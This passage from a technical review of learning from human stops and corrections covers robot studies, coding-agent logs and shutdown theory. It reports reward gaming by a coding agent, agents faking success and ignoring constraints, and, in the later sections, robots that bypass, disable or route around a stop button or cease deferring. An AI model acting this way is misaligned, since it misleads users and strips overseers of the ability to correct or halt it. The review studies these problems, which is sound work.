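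The researchers measured the effect of delay itself with a simulated expert and a simulated humanoid body. With datasets of the same size, HG-DAgger, which learns only from the expert's actions, scored 4,165 with low delays, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with high delays. In runs with 150 interventions and high delays, the new method scored 3,863, about 520 points above HG-DAgger. Reducing delays from high to low raised HG-DAgger's score by more, about 820 points. A baseline that learned costs by adding noise to expert actions, without any delay labels, scored 3,587, so the labels don't account for the whole gain. A method that used ordinary comparisons scored 3,739. Most of these scores have standard deviations of around 300.

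Human experts supervised three driving simulations. Some of their delays were unprompted, either because they didn't react in time or because they waited to see whether the car would recover. On the motorway task, 34 per cent of drives under the new method ended early, for instance in a crash, compared with 85 per cent under HG-DAgger. The new method's figure rose to 58 per cent when the researchers replaced the experts' own delay labels with the levels they had asked the experts to aim for. The difference was much smaller at an intersection, at 40 against 45 per cent. Part of the motorway gain also came from extra unsupervised drives, since 50 per cent ended early without them. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many people took part.

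*TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) addresses a related problem, in which the learner must use sparse safety feedback to identify which parts of a trajectory are to blame when nobody has defined what is safe.

### Stopping for danger ahead

A cautious supervisor may press stop well before anything goes wrong. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, model such a person in order to work out which states are dangerous. The learner already knows the reward for its task, and has to infer only a danger score $c$ for each state and action. The probability of a stop in state $s$ is

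$$P(\text{stop} \mid s, \pi) = 1 - \exp\left(-\alpha\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s, \pi\right]\right)$$

This model has the same form as Baur and colleagues' patience model, but it adds up expected danger instead of past mistakes. $\alpha$ measures how cautious the supervisor is, and $\gamma$ measures how far ahead they look. If the only danger is one point of harm five steps away and $\alpha = 1$, the probability that the supervisor stops the robot is 28 per cent with $\gamma = 0.8$ and 60 per cent with $\gamma = 0.98$. If the harm is 50 steps away, the first supervisor almost never stops the robot, while the second still does so 31 per cent of the time. A learner that assumes too small a $\gamma$ will therefore look for the danger too close to where the robot stopped.

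The policy $\pi$ in the formula is the robot's own policy, or the one the supervisor believes it has. An owner might stop the robot at the edge of the carpet because it has always turned towards the chair there. If a later version turns towards the wall, the old stop is no longer evidence against entering the carpet. The learner therefore stores each run, whether or not someone stopped it, with the policy in use at the time. It uses Bayes' theorem to update its beliefs about the danger scores. It models these scores as a weighted sum of features so that they carry over to states it hasn't visited.

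Poletti and colleagues tested this on a simulated agent that had to reach a goal among five hazards. After 100 rounds of feedback from a simulated teacher, with ten pieces of feedback per round, the agent violated the constraints less than agents trained only to reach the goal, and earned about five times the reward of the best of them. The teacher followed the same formula the learner assumed, so the test shows that the inference works when the learner's model of the human is right.

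They then asked 100 volunteers to watch nine videos of an agent that hit at most one hazard per episode. The volunteers reported whether they would have stopped it and, if so, at which time step. In three of the four episodes the researchers plotted, the median human stopping time was close to the model's time for at least one of four values of $\gamma$. This is a lenient test, because the best value could differ between episodes. The volunteers were also judging recordings, so the study doesn't measure how quickly someone would reach a real button.

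### Watching a good robot and a bad one

Zhu and colleagues raised the delay during training because they expected experts to trust a better policy and watch it less closely. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) started from a similar idea in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, but found that people corrected the more competent robot sooner.

Sixty people each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to place a shape in the hole of the matching colour, and could push the arm whenever they chose. For half of them, the arm was set to succeed in 75 per cent of attempts, and for the rest in only 25 per cent. The researchers also varied how the arm moved. *Predictable* motion took a short, efficient route. *Legible* motion exaggerated the direction of travel so that a watcher could guess the target early, while illegible motion first headed towards the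 wrong targets. The participants believed the arm was learning from them, but it was following a fixed script.

| Measure | Robot that usually succeeds | Robot that usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| Time until correction, predictable motion | 13.5 s | 14.3 s |
| Time until correction, legible motion | 13.6 s | 14.8 s |
| Share of route left, predictable motion | 14% | 5% |
| Share of route left, legible motion | 16% | 4% |

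Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a good robot to a higher standard and give a bad one the benefit of the doubt. The researchers treated each correction as independent even though many came from the same person, so their significance tests probably overstate how certain the result is. If the pattern holds, a learner can't treat an early correction as a sign of a worse mistake, because the robot's record also affects when people step in.

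Participants also needlessly corrected 9.8 per cent of the attempts that the better robot would have completed, compared with 2.0 per cent for the worse one. The paper reports that they missed 2.8 per cent of the better robot's failures and 11.3 per cent of the worse one's. But these rates imply about 610 corrections of the better robot and 1,290 of the worse one, whereas the appendix lists 539 and 1,411. Swapping the two miss rates gives about 570 and 1,410, which is much closer. People may therefore have missed a larger share of the better robot's failures, as the researchers originally predicted.

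How often people miss failures matters if silence is treated as approval. If people miss 2.8 per cent of the better robot's failures, silence is 32 times as likely during a good attempt as during a bad one, but if they miss 11.3 per cent, it is only 8 times as likely.

Wang and colleagues consider missed corrections more harmful than needless ones, because a needless correction usually still moves the shape to the right hole. The lander tests suggested that needless stops are more harmful than missed ones, since a stop doesn't show what to do instead.

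Legible motion didn't measurably improve people's judgement of when to step in. The study also found that the effort people put into a correction is little evidence of its precision, although the two are commonly assumed to go together. Their rank correlation was at most 0.18 in any condition, and it almost disappeared when the worse robot moved legibly.

### Assuming the wrong reliability

An engineer can roughly allow for all these lapses by assuming a less reliable human, which means a smaller rationality parameter $\beta$. Overestimating $\beta$ is worse than underestimating it, because the larger the assumed $\beta$, the more strongly a single human mistake counts against the true reward. Ghosal and colleagues show that if the human passes over an option that is better by $g$ points, the probability of the human's choice under the true reward is at most $e^{-\beta g}$.

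Suppose the owner presses stop by accident just as the robot sets off on the wall route. Finishing is worth 6 to this owner and halting is worth 0. The learner starts out thinking that the owner is equally likely to be someone who doesn't care about docking, for whom both options are worth 0:

| Assumed $\beta$ | Belief in the real owner after the accidental stop | Quiet runs needed to return to at least 50% | Belief after one quiet run, had there been no accident |
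|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 8 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 41% | 2 | 56% |

With the lower value, the learner learns less from a correct response but recovers much faster from a wrong one. Ghosal and colleagues also prove that if the human never errs, the true reward remains among the best-fitting candidates whatever value of $\beta$ the learner assumes. An extremely low value still isn't safe, because at $\beta = 0$ every reward fits equally well and the learner learns nothing.

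In their grid worlds, a learner that estimated $\beta$ from feedback on known rewards did about as well as one given the true value. When the feedback was poor, it did much better than a learner that assumed a default of 1. Fitting $\beta$ also helped with some systematic biases in demonstrations, such as caring too much about immediate rewards, but not with excessive optimism or pessimism. A reaction delay is also systematic, since it always makes the stop later. Lowering $\beta$ makes the learner less confident in what it infers from a late stop, but doesn't make it look for the cause in earlier behavior.

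The assumed $\beta$ also affects which kind of feedback a learner chooses to ask for. When simulated people were equally reliable at every kind of feedback, demonstrations were the most informative at high $\beta$ and comparisons at low $\beta$. A very unreliable person picks almost at random from everything they could demonstrate, and many of those options reveal little about the reward. A comparison can limit the choice to two informative options. A learner that overestimates how well someone can demonstrate will therefore keep asking for demonstrations when a comparison would teach it more.

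Seven people tried this in a grid world where slippery controls made demonstrations difficult. Fitting $\beta$ to each person improved learning from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the learner could choose between demonstrations and comparisons. The study didn't ask people for stops, so an engineer would need to calibrate $\beta$ for those separately.

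One way to estimate $\beta$ is to tell someone which reward to pursue and see how often they choose correctly. If they choose correctly between stopping and continuing nine times out of ten when the better option is ahead by 2 points, the best estimate is $\beta = \ln(9)/2$, or about 1.1. But someone with a 90 per cent chance of choosing correctly each time would get all ten right 35 per cent of the time, and the best-fitting $\beta$ would then be infinite. Small calibration sets can therefore lead to overestimating $\beta$, which is the more harmful error, so it is prudent to cap the estimate or combine it with a cautious prior.

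### Checking the human model

Staging faults is the most direct way to measure delay. During an ordinary session, the engineer makes the robot do something wrong but harmless, then records the time from when the fault becomes visible to when the person responds. The engineer should keep the full distribution of delays, because an average is not enough for the formula for spreading blame. Sudden faults and slow drifts need separate estimates, since people may take much longer to notice a drift or may wait to see whether it corrects itself.

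The same sessions can show how often people miss faults or stop good runs, as in Wang and colleagues' study. With only 30 staged faults, someone who catches them all could still have a true miss rate of almost 10 per cent. If the owner stops a supposedly good run, the engineer needs to ask why, because the owner may have objected to something the engineer didn't know about. These tests are worth repeating after a major update, since people may treat a more capable robot differently.

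The log should record whether anyone was watching, based for example on whether the live view was open and what the person says when asked afterwards. Staged faults can test this record as well. If people with the live view open miss half of the obvious faults, an open view doesn't show that they were paying attention.

Finally, the engineer can test the human model by fitting it to some people or sessions and predicting stops in others. Neighbouring steps from one run are too similar for a fair test. Overall accuracy is misleading when interventions are rare. In the *Q-OIL* test data, always predicting "no intervention" would have been right about 92 per cent of the time. A better test counts both false alarms and missed interventions, and compares them with random predictions made at the same rate. The timing and location of the errors can help to find their cause. If real stops consistently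 come three steps after the predicted ones, the model probably needs a longer delay. If the unexpected stops all happen in one room, the owner may care about something there that the robot doesn't measure.

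## Interruptions and corrections of language-model agents

Most of the evidence so far comes from robots and small simulations. The largest public records of people stopping and correcting AI systems now come from programming, where developers supervise agents built on language models. A coding agent works in a loop. The model reads the conversation, makes a *tool call* (such as opening a file, editing it or running a command), reads the result and chooses the next call. A *turn* begins with the user's message and ends with the agent's reply, and a *session* is a series of turns.

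Suppose a developer asks an agent to make a failing date test pass. The agent edits the date parser and then starts to install a new date library. Pressing stop would be an emergency stop, sending a message such as "use the standard library" would be a correction, and repairing the parser by hand would be an override.

The request and the first edit happen whether or not the developer halts the session, so they cancel out, as do the robot's steps on the carpet before it is halted. Under the halt-or-carry-on model, the stop is feedback only on how the rest of the agent's plan compares with leaving the files as they are. The engineer again has to decide what a halt represents. Unless the tool undoes the agent's changes, a half-edited parser stays in the project, just as the halted robot stays on the carpet.

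Unlike a robot owner's redrawn route, a written correction describes a better trajectory without supplying one. For example, many programs would satisfy a developer's instruction to use only the standard library, so the instruction describes a set of trajectories. The learner sees a specific one when the agent tries again, and the developer may dislike that attempt too. The two attempts form a reliable comparison only if the developer preferred the second.

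### Interruptions and pushback in SWE-chat

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected sessions from developers who chose to log their work in public code repositories. The April 2026 release held about 6,000 sessions. By September the dataset had grown to almost 18,000, from more than 700 repositories, with over 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls.

The researchers distinguish hard interruptions, which halt the agent during a turn, from pushback, which comes in a message after the turn ends. In the April data, users interrupted in 5 per cent of turns and pushed back in 41 per cent. The September figures, for sessions with the agent Claude Code, are 4.5 per cent for interruptions and 45.7 per cent for pushback.

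| Response | What the user does | Example from the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Supplies missing information or redirects the work | The agent overlooked a data field that was available to it, and the user pointed this out |
| Rejection | Undoes or refuses the work | The user reverted changes the agent had saved and asked for a completely different approach |
| Failure report | Reports that the result doesn't work | The agent announced a successful fix, and the user sent a screenshot of the feature still broken |
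| Hard interruption | Halts the agent mid-turn | The user wanted a project's README file updated, but the agent began running installation commands. The user halted it and repeated the request word for word |

A user who rejects finished work ranks it below the project's earlier state. A report that a feature failed may reveal nothing new about what the user values, because everyone already wanted the feature to work. The interruption in the last row is more informative than most stops, because the user's repeated request shows that they hadn't changed their mind.

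The interruption rate is more reliable than the pushback rate, because the logs record interruptions directly, while a language model classified the other messages. On 100 messages that people had also labelled, the model's labels matched theirs 79 per cent of the time for whether a message was pushback and 67 per cent of the time for its type. If the error rate is the same throughout the dataset, the true share of pushback could be anywhere from 25 per cent (if every error was a false alarm) to 67 per cent (if every error was a miss).

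The labelling rules also count a change of direction as a correction, so "On second thought, skip the tests" gets the same label as "you changed the wrong file". Training on the label alone would penalise the agent for writing tests the user had originally wanted.

Users often stop agents at the point where planning ends and execution begins. The tool call that marks this point was the last one in 14.7 per cent of interrupted turns, although it makes up only 0.1 per cent of all tool calls. These users could see a finished plan and no code had changed yet, so their stops are evidence about the plan.

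The dataset also misses sessions in which the user gave up on the agent's output altogether, because it includes logs only when a developer saves the resulting work. About 16 per cent of its sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the logging tool.

### Experience, approval and silence

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users of the company's Claude Code agent interrupt it in 5 per cent of turns when they have around 10 sessions of experience, and in around 9 per cent when they have more. Experienced users are also more likely to let the agent run without approving individual actions. New users do this in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions.

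Anthropic suggests that newcomers approve each action before it happens and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and interrupt it when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks.

Automatic approval changes what a learner can infer from silence. Someone who manually approves the installation of a date library has seen the command and chosen to allow it. With automatic approval, the installation goes ahead whether or not anyone is looking.

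Even attentive users deliberately leave some choices to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates from about 400,000 sessions that people make about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. A developer who doesn't object to how an agent wrote a function may like it or have decided not to read it.

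Interruption rates are a poor guide to the quality of language-model agents, as they were for robots. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But Baumann and colleagues found that interruption and pushback rates stayed roughly level from January to September 2026, even though the share of agent-written code that ended up in users' saved work rose from 44 per cent in the April release to 59 per cent in the September release. Users may have asked more of better agents, and the mix of agents and projects also changed between the releases.

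### What the next message adds

Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32 per cent, users wanted to provide missing technical context or corrections. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users had enough help to continue alone in 7 per cent, wanted to take the next step themselves in another 7 per cent, and had changed the requirements in 5 per cent. Even the largest group includes cases where the agent made no mistake, since it can't use context that nobody gave it. A learner that penalised the last action before every interruption would often penalise reasonable actions.

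The message after a stop can separate these cases. If $z$ is the reason for the stop and $m$ is the message, the learner's belief about the reward $r$ becomes

$$P(r \mid \text{stop}, m) \propto P(r) \sum_z P(\text{stop}, z \mid r)\, P(m \mid z, r)$$

Suppose the learner thinks the developer is equally likely to object to new packages or not to mind them. When the installation begins, either kind of developer has a 5 per cent chance of stopping it for an unrelated reason. A developer who objects, and has no unrelated reason to stop, notices the installation and halts it 10 per cent of the time. The chance of a stop is therefore 14.5 per cent if the developer objects and 5 per cent if not, so the stop alone raises the learner's probability of an objection from 50 to 74 per cent. The table assumes that both kinds of developer would word an unrelated reason in the same way.

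| Next message | Reason for the stop | Belief that the developer objects to packages |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Unknown | 74% |
| "Don't add packages" | Wrong action | Close to 100% |
| "Leave the dates, the login page is down" | Changed mind | 50% |
| "This session is costing too much" | Cost | 50% |
| "I can't wait any longer, I'll finish it" | Impatience | 50% |
| "I meant the test in the billing folder" | Unclear request | 50% |

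The last four messages explain the stop without the package, so the learner's belief returns to where it began.

Corrections don't always show what caused the problem. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 coding sessions, including some from SWE-chat, and extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent had done. A language model attributed 36 per cent of these episodes to the agent's failure to follow a clear instruction and 15 per cent to an ambiguous or incomplete request. In 27 per cent, the log didn't show the cause. The model's labels for causes matched human experts' labels 72 per cent of the time.

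Corrections can easily teach an agent the wrong lesson when the original request was ambiguous. In one episode, a developer asked for pagination and wanted numbered pages, but the agent built a page that kept loading as the user scrolled. Penalising the code would teach the agent to avoid a reasonable design. The objection is better treated as evidence of what this developer prefers, or of when the agent should ask a question.

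Tang and colleagues also report that 91 per cent of the fixes visible in the logs followed explicit pushback. This high share is partly a product of their method, which counted an episode only if the developer had objected. The method therefore missed most mistakes that the agent corrected unprompted or that the developer fixed in the editor without comment.

A message can also help locate the mistake. With a physical robot, much of the delay before a stop is human reaction time, but a coding agent's work can look sensible long after it has gone wrong. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that agents which had misdiagnosed a problem kept repairing the wrong thing for a median of 21 steps. If the developer then presses stop, penalizing the last step may punish a harmless command. A message such as "The fault is in the settings file" identifies the diagnosis as the mistake. The same study found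 that agents fabricated success in 26 per cent of failed runs, so a user who reads only the agent's report may never object.

Some users leave no explanation. Among sessions that ran into trouble, Anthropic judged that 19 per cent of those by apparent novices ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5 to 7 per cent of those by everyone else. Training only on explained corrections would underrepresent the problems novices found.

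### Reasons that reach beyond the run

The trajectory-local lemma limits a stop to the features that appear in the run it interrupts. A written reason has no such limit. Suppose the developer halts the installation and writes, "Don't add packages, and never change the customer database." The agent had not gone near the database, so no number of stops on this run could constrain the weight for changing it. If the reward includes such a weight, the sentence gives

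$$w_{\text{database}} < 0$$

without any comparison of two trajectories. One sentence can also constrain several weights, whereas a stop gives one inequality that mixes everything left in the plan.

The learner still has to decide how widely a reason applies. "Use the standard library" might apply only to this fix, to the whole project or to everything the developer writes. The developer will have to repeat the reason if the learner reads it too narrowly, while too broad a reading will make the agent refuse packages that another project needs. Showing the developer a plan that uses a package in a different project would help settle this.

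An agent may also fail to act on a reason it has received. The most common problem in Tang and colleagues' data was that agents broke an explicit constraint, which happened in 38 per cent of episodes and sometimes continued after repeated pushback. *Wink* (2026) tested automated course corrections for coding agents. The agent disregarded the correction in 37 per cent of the reviewed sessions where it did not recover. These corrections came from software, so the rate for human corrections may differ.

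Problems also recur between sessions. After a session with at least one objection, the next session in the same repository also contained an objection 52 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent after a session without any. Difficult projects and demanding developers could explain part of this difference, but developers will also have to repeat corrections to an agent that retains nothing between sessions.

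### Training on edits

When a user edits an agent's text or code, the log holds both the original and the edited version. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes two ways to use them. An engineer can train the model to reproduce the edited version, which resembles copying an override, or to prefer the edited version to the original, which treats the edit as a correction. The second method concentrates on what the user changed. If it scores each version by summing the log-probabilities of its words, everything before the first edit cancels when the two scores are compared.

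Both methods can go wrong if the user knew something that the model did not. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) studied notes that a commercial product had drafted and clinicians had edited. From a collection of 30,000 patient encounters, it estimates that over 45 per cent of edited notes contain at least one addition or change that the model's inputs don't support. If a clinician adds a laboratory result that the model never received, a model trained to reproduce the edited note learns to invent laboratory results.

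As a remedy, the researchers split each edit into the smallest changes that have a single purpose. They then undo the changes that the inputs don't support and those that reflect only one clinician's style, and train on the rest.

Real edited notes are private, so the study used simulated edits. Three small language models drafted summaries for 5,821 hospital admissions, and a larger model edited the drafts to match what clinicians had written. Training on all the edits brought the summaries closer to the clinicians' versions on several measures but also added unsupported claims. Filtering the edits by type kept much of the improvement and largely avoided those claims. The same classification of edits guided both the simulation and the filter, which probably made the simulated edits easier to sort than real ones.

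### Training on acceptance and rejection

Code completion gives a simpler signal, since the user either accepts a suggestion or doesn't. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its completion model on these responses. The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If that is a relative increase and both models had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1 per cent, because 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01. In that case, the acceptance rate rose mostly because the new model withheld suggestions that users would have rejected.

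Developers also have to decide what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a completion tool that records a rejection if the user doesn't accept within 10 seconds. If an attentive user accepts 90 per cent of good suggestions and 20 per cent of bad ones, a recorded rejection is eight times as likely for a bad suggestion as for a good one. If the user is looking at the screen only 70 per cent of the time, the ratio falls to about 2.3, because suggestions the user never saw are also recorded as rejections. A learner that assumes the user is always looking will treat each rejection as much stronger evidence of a bad suggestion than it is.

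Cursor has also trained Composer, its coding agent, on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which they collect reactions, turn them into rewards, and update, test and release the model. In a comparison with live users, the agent's edits persisted in the code 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Both measure user reactions, so they don't show how much the quality of the code improved.

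Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. The engineers had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make an invalid call on tasks where it was likely to fail. The engineers then counted those calls as negative examples, which fixed the problem. Later the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until the engineers changed the reward. The simulated lander similarly avoided stops by never approaching the ground.

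Developers can train models on written reasons more directly. According to Random Chaos, an anonymous technology site and therefore a weak source, Cursor trained a later version of Composer by inserting a short corrective hint where the model had gone wrong. Suppose the model starts installing a package 40 per cent of the time, but only 2 per cent of the time after the hint "use the standard library". Training then moves the rate without the hint towards 2 per cent. This method uses the content of the correction and places it near the mistake, without first inferring a reward.

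### Which results carry over from robots

The limits on comparisons and stops also apply to any reward summed over steps. Comparing two answers to the same request can't show how valuable the request was, and a developer won't stop a mediocre repair if finishing it is better than abandoning it.

The measurements of saturation are harder to transfer to language models. Larian and colleagues could compute the volume of the feasible region because their reward had two weights. A language model's standard for good code can't be reduced to a short list of weights, so the ranking Larian and colleagues gave for demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and stops remains a hypothesis for coding agents. Baumann and colleagues, like Tang and colleagues, measured how often developers object, which doesn't show how much a model learns from one more objection. Training separate models on growing numbers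 of corrections or stops, then testing them on new developers and projects, would show where the benefit of each kind of feedback levels off.

The experiments with prior policies give some reason for optimism, because a language model can already do much of its task before anyone interrupts it. But if engineers repeatedly retrain an agent on user reactions, each version becomes the prior for the next, and the prior may eventually contain little information that the reactions don't. The lander experiments did not test repeated retraining.

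When a user stops a coding agent, an engineer can also copy the project at that moment and let the agent continue in isolation, which is difficult to do with a physical robot. This shows one way the agent might have continued, but not how the user would have reacted. Jackson and colleagues find users much harder to simulate than the computer.

Software is unusually easy to check because a developer can run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic cautions that where checking an agent's output takes the same expertise as producing it, users may be slower to move from approving each action to monitoring the agent's work as a whole, or may oversee it differently. A lawyer may not notice a mistake in a contract that an agent drafted until long after the session has ended, in which case the log would contain no interruption.

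## Shutdown signals that the learner can influence

In most of the examples so far, the system acts and a person decides whether to stop it. Sometimes the system can influence that decision. A cleaning robot might cross the living room only when nobody is there to press the button, and a coding agent might run a command without asking for approval. A system has an incentive to behave this way if being stopped lowers the score it plans or is trained to maximise. The strength of that incentive depends on what the system infers from a stop and on how its training treats one.

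### Acting, switching off or waiting

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to a single decision. A robot has one action available and is unsure how much the human would value it. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot's goal is to earn reward for the human, but only the human knows what that reward is.

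Suppose the action is worth +3 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4, and being off is worth 0. If the human never makes a mistake, the averages are

$$\text{act: } 0.6 \times 3 - 0.4 \times 2 = 1.0 \qquad \text{wait: } 0.6 \times 3 + 0.4 \times 0 = 1.8$$

Waiting is worth 0.8 more because the human prevents a loss of 2 in four cases out of ten, and this difference is the value of the information in the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a faultless human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

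The result depends on the human's choice being related to the reward. If the human tossed a coin to decide whether to press the button, waiting would be worth only 0.5. A robot that models the human's button presses as random therefore has no reason to leave the switch working.

Real people fall somewhere in between. If $p$ is the robot's belief that the action is good, and the human makes the wrong choice with probability $e$ in each direction, then

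$$\text{wait} = 3p(1-e) - 2(1-p)e$$

| Belief that the action is good | Act at once | Wait, human never errs | Wait, human errs 20% of the time | Error rate above which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.00 | 1.80 | 1.28 | 31% |
| 86% | 2.29 | 2.57 | 2.00 | 10% |
| 95% | 2.75 | 2.85 | 2.26 | 3% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The advantage of waiting over the next best option is

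$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\, P(\text{correction})$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, and $\pi'$ is how fast that probability rises with the action's value. A correction is any decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if corrections came at random. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the human responds to what is at stake. With a faultless human and a mean of 1, waiting gains 0.40 at a standard deviation of 2, but only 0.08 at a standard deviation of 1.

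### A stop that can no longer change the decision

Learning from stops can move a robot from the first row of the table to the last. Suppose the owner stops the cleaning robot on the direct route, and the robot concludes that the owner doesn't want it to come close to people. It is now 95 per cent sure that the detour behind the chair is good. If this owner errs 20 per cent of the time, waiting for approval of the detour is worth 2.26 and going ahead is worth 2.75.

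Waiting loses its value because the owner's answer can't change what the robot would do. If the owner said "stop", the robot's belief would fall from 95 to 83 per cent, but the detour would still be worth 2.1 on average, so the robot would treat the stop as a probable mistake. At 60 per cent, the same stop would have lowered its belief to 27 per cent, and it would have stayed off. The robot no longer has a reason to heed another stop because of what the first one allowed it to learn.

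Even approval has this effect. If a robot that is 60 per cent sure about an action gets the owner's permission once, its confidence rises to 86 per cent, which is high enough that it no longer benefits from asking the same owner about that action.

A designer could make the robot less sure than the evidence warrants, for instance by having it treat its observations as very noisy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this and found that the robot had a stronger incentive to wait but eventually earned less reward, because it was worse at identifying good actions. The loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

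### When obedience is the better policy

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order from a human in each of many rounds. The robot uses all the orders so far to estimate the reward, then takes the action that scores best on that estimate. If its model of the human is correct, a robot that acts on its average estimate never does worse on average than one that follows every order, and it does better when the human makes mistakes. In the paper's simulations, a robot of this general type became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were right.

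That is a reasonable way to treat orders if the robot's list of features is complete. Suppose three routes cross zero, two and four carpet tiles, and the owner orders the robot to take the two-tile route because it is the only one that avoids a glass vase. No weight on carpet makes two tiles better than both zero and four, so a robot that measures only carpet would never follow the order. When Milli and colleagues removed features from the simulated robot's model, it obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Adding irrelevant features made it more obedient, and it still eventually reached the best possible performance.

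Milli and colleagues propose a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks its own model. The check uses the simplest estimate, which picks the weights that make an order most likely. After only one order, a robot using this estimate should agree with that order, provided that some set of weights could justify it. If it often disagrees, its model is probably missing a feature, and it should keep obeying. In the simulation, a ten-round trial improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when none were. The paper concludes that robots should "err on the side of obedience" until their models are more trustworthy.

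### Errors the robot doesn't know it could make

The check has to run on the software that might be faulty. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that can't tell two of the human's actions apart. If, for example, it records "stop" and "slow down" as the same order, it will predict the human's orders perfectly, pass the trial and then slow down every time the human says "stop".

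Carey's main argument uses a small game. A safe action is worth 1 to the human, and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, depending on a preference that the robot doesn't know. The robot correctly treats the two possibilities as equally likely. In one case out of ten, a programmer's sign error makes the robot score the −50 outcome as +54, but the robot assigns no probability to this error.

The faulty robot always takes the risky action. The human loses 50 in 5 per cent of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game, and gains at most 2 in each of the others, so the average payoff is at most −0.6. A stop button doesn't help if the robot treats a press as advice. The press is informative about the human's preference, but the faulty robot prefers the risky action whichever preference the human has, so the information can't change its decision. The robot can therefore ignore the button even when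 it is as uncertain about the human's preference as the off-switch game requires.

Carey then tries several repairs:

| Design | What the faulty robot does | Best average for the human |
|---|---|---|
| A stop is only advice | Ignores it | Negative |
| The code forces the robot to obey a stop | Stops | 0.9 |
| The same, but the robot can take a path around the button | Takes that path | Negative |
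| A large reward for being shut down | Shuts down, as the working robot also does | 0 |
| Compensation for the reward lost by stopping, where avoiding the button costs a little | Stops | 0.9 |
| The same compensation, where avoiding the button earns a little | Avoids the button | Negative |

The last two rows differ only in a trivial loss or gain, so this kind of compensation is a fragile protection. Carey instead recommends a small override module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the reward function, the prior beliefs or the list of actions is wrong. The rest of the system would also need a slight incentive to keep the module. The paper doesn't show how to build such a system, but Carey thinks it is feasible.

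The sign error is an extreme case, but overconfidence does similar damage. If the robot is 95 per cent sure that its actions are good when only 60 per cent of them are, bypassing an owner who errs 20 per cent of the time earns it 1.00 on average, whereas waiting would have earned 1.28.

### Deference that lasts only while the robot is learning

Another objection applies even if the robot's uncertainty is well founded. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that a robot which knows less than we do about its own goal has a better option than letting us shut it down. It can observe us until it has learned everything we could teach it, and then it has no reason to defer.

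In the off-switch game, waiting is worth 1.28 to the robot if its owner errs 20 per cent of the time. If the robot could instead disable the button and study the owner's habits until it knew for certain whether the action was good, and only then decide, that would be worth 1.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the button is the robot's only source of information about the reward in their game, and that other sources could make it worthwhile to disable the button first and learn afterwards.

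Defenders of the uncertainty approach can reply that a robot which has learned the true reward does no harm by ignoring a mistaken stop, so the objection matters only if the robot becomes certain of something false. That can easily happen. Feedback in a single house can fail to distinguish two different owners, and a robot with no feature for the vase can grow steadily more confident about carpet. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It is uncertain only about the colour, so asking people about their preferences would never make it reconsider the paperclips.

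The critics want the robot to allow for errors in the rule by which it learns. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* says that this rule may be wrong in a way that "isn't just one more kind of uncertainty to be summed over". In its current form, this idea can't be added to the equations above, because they handle uncertainty only by averaging over possibilities that someone has listed. Uncertainty gives a robot a reason to heed shutdown signals while it learns, but doesn't protect against mistakes in how it learns.

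### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and shows that the best joint strategy can involve the robot bypassing the human, even when the human is perfectly rational.

In their example, an assistant has some code that would delete files for a user. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

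| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
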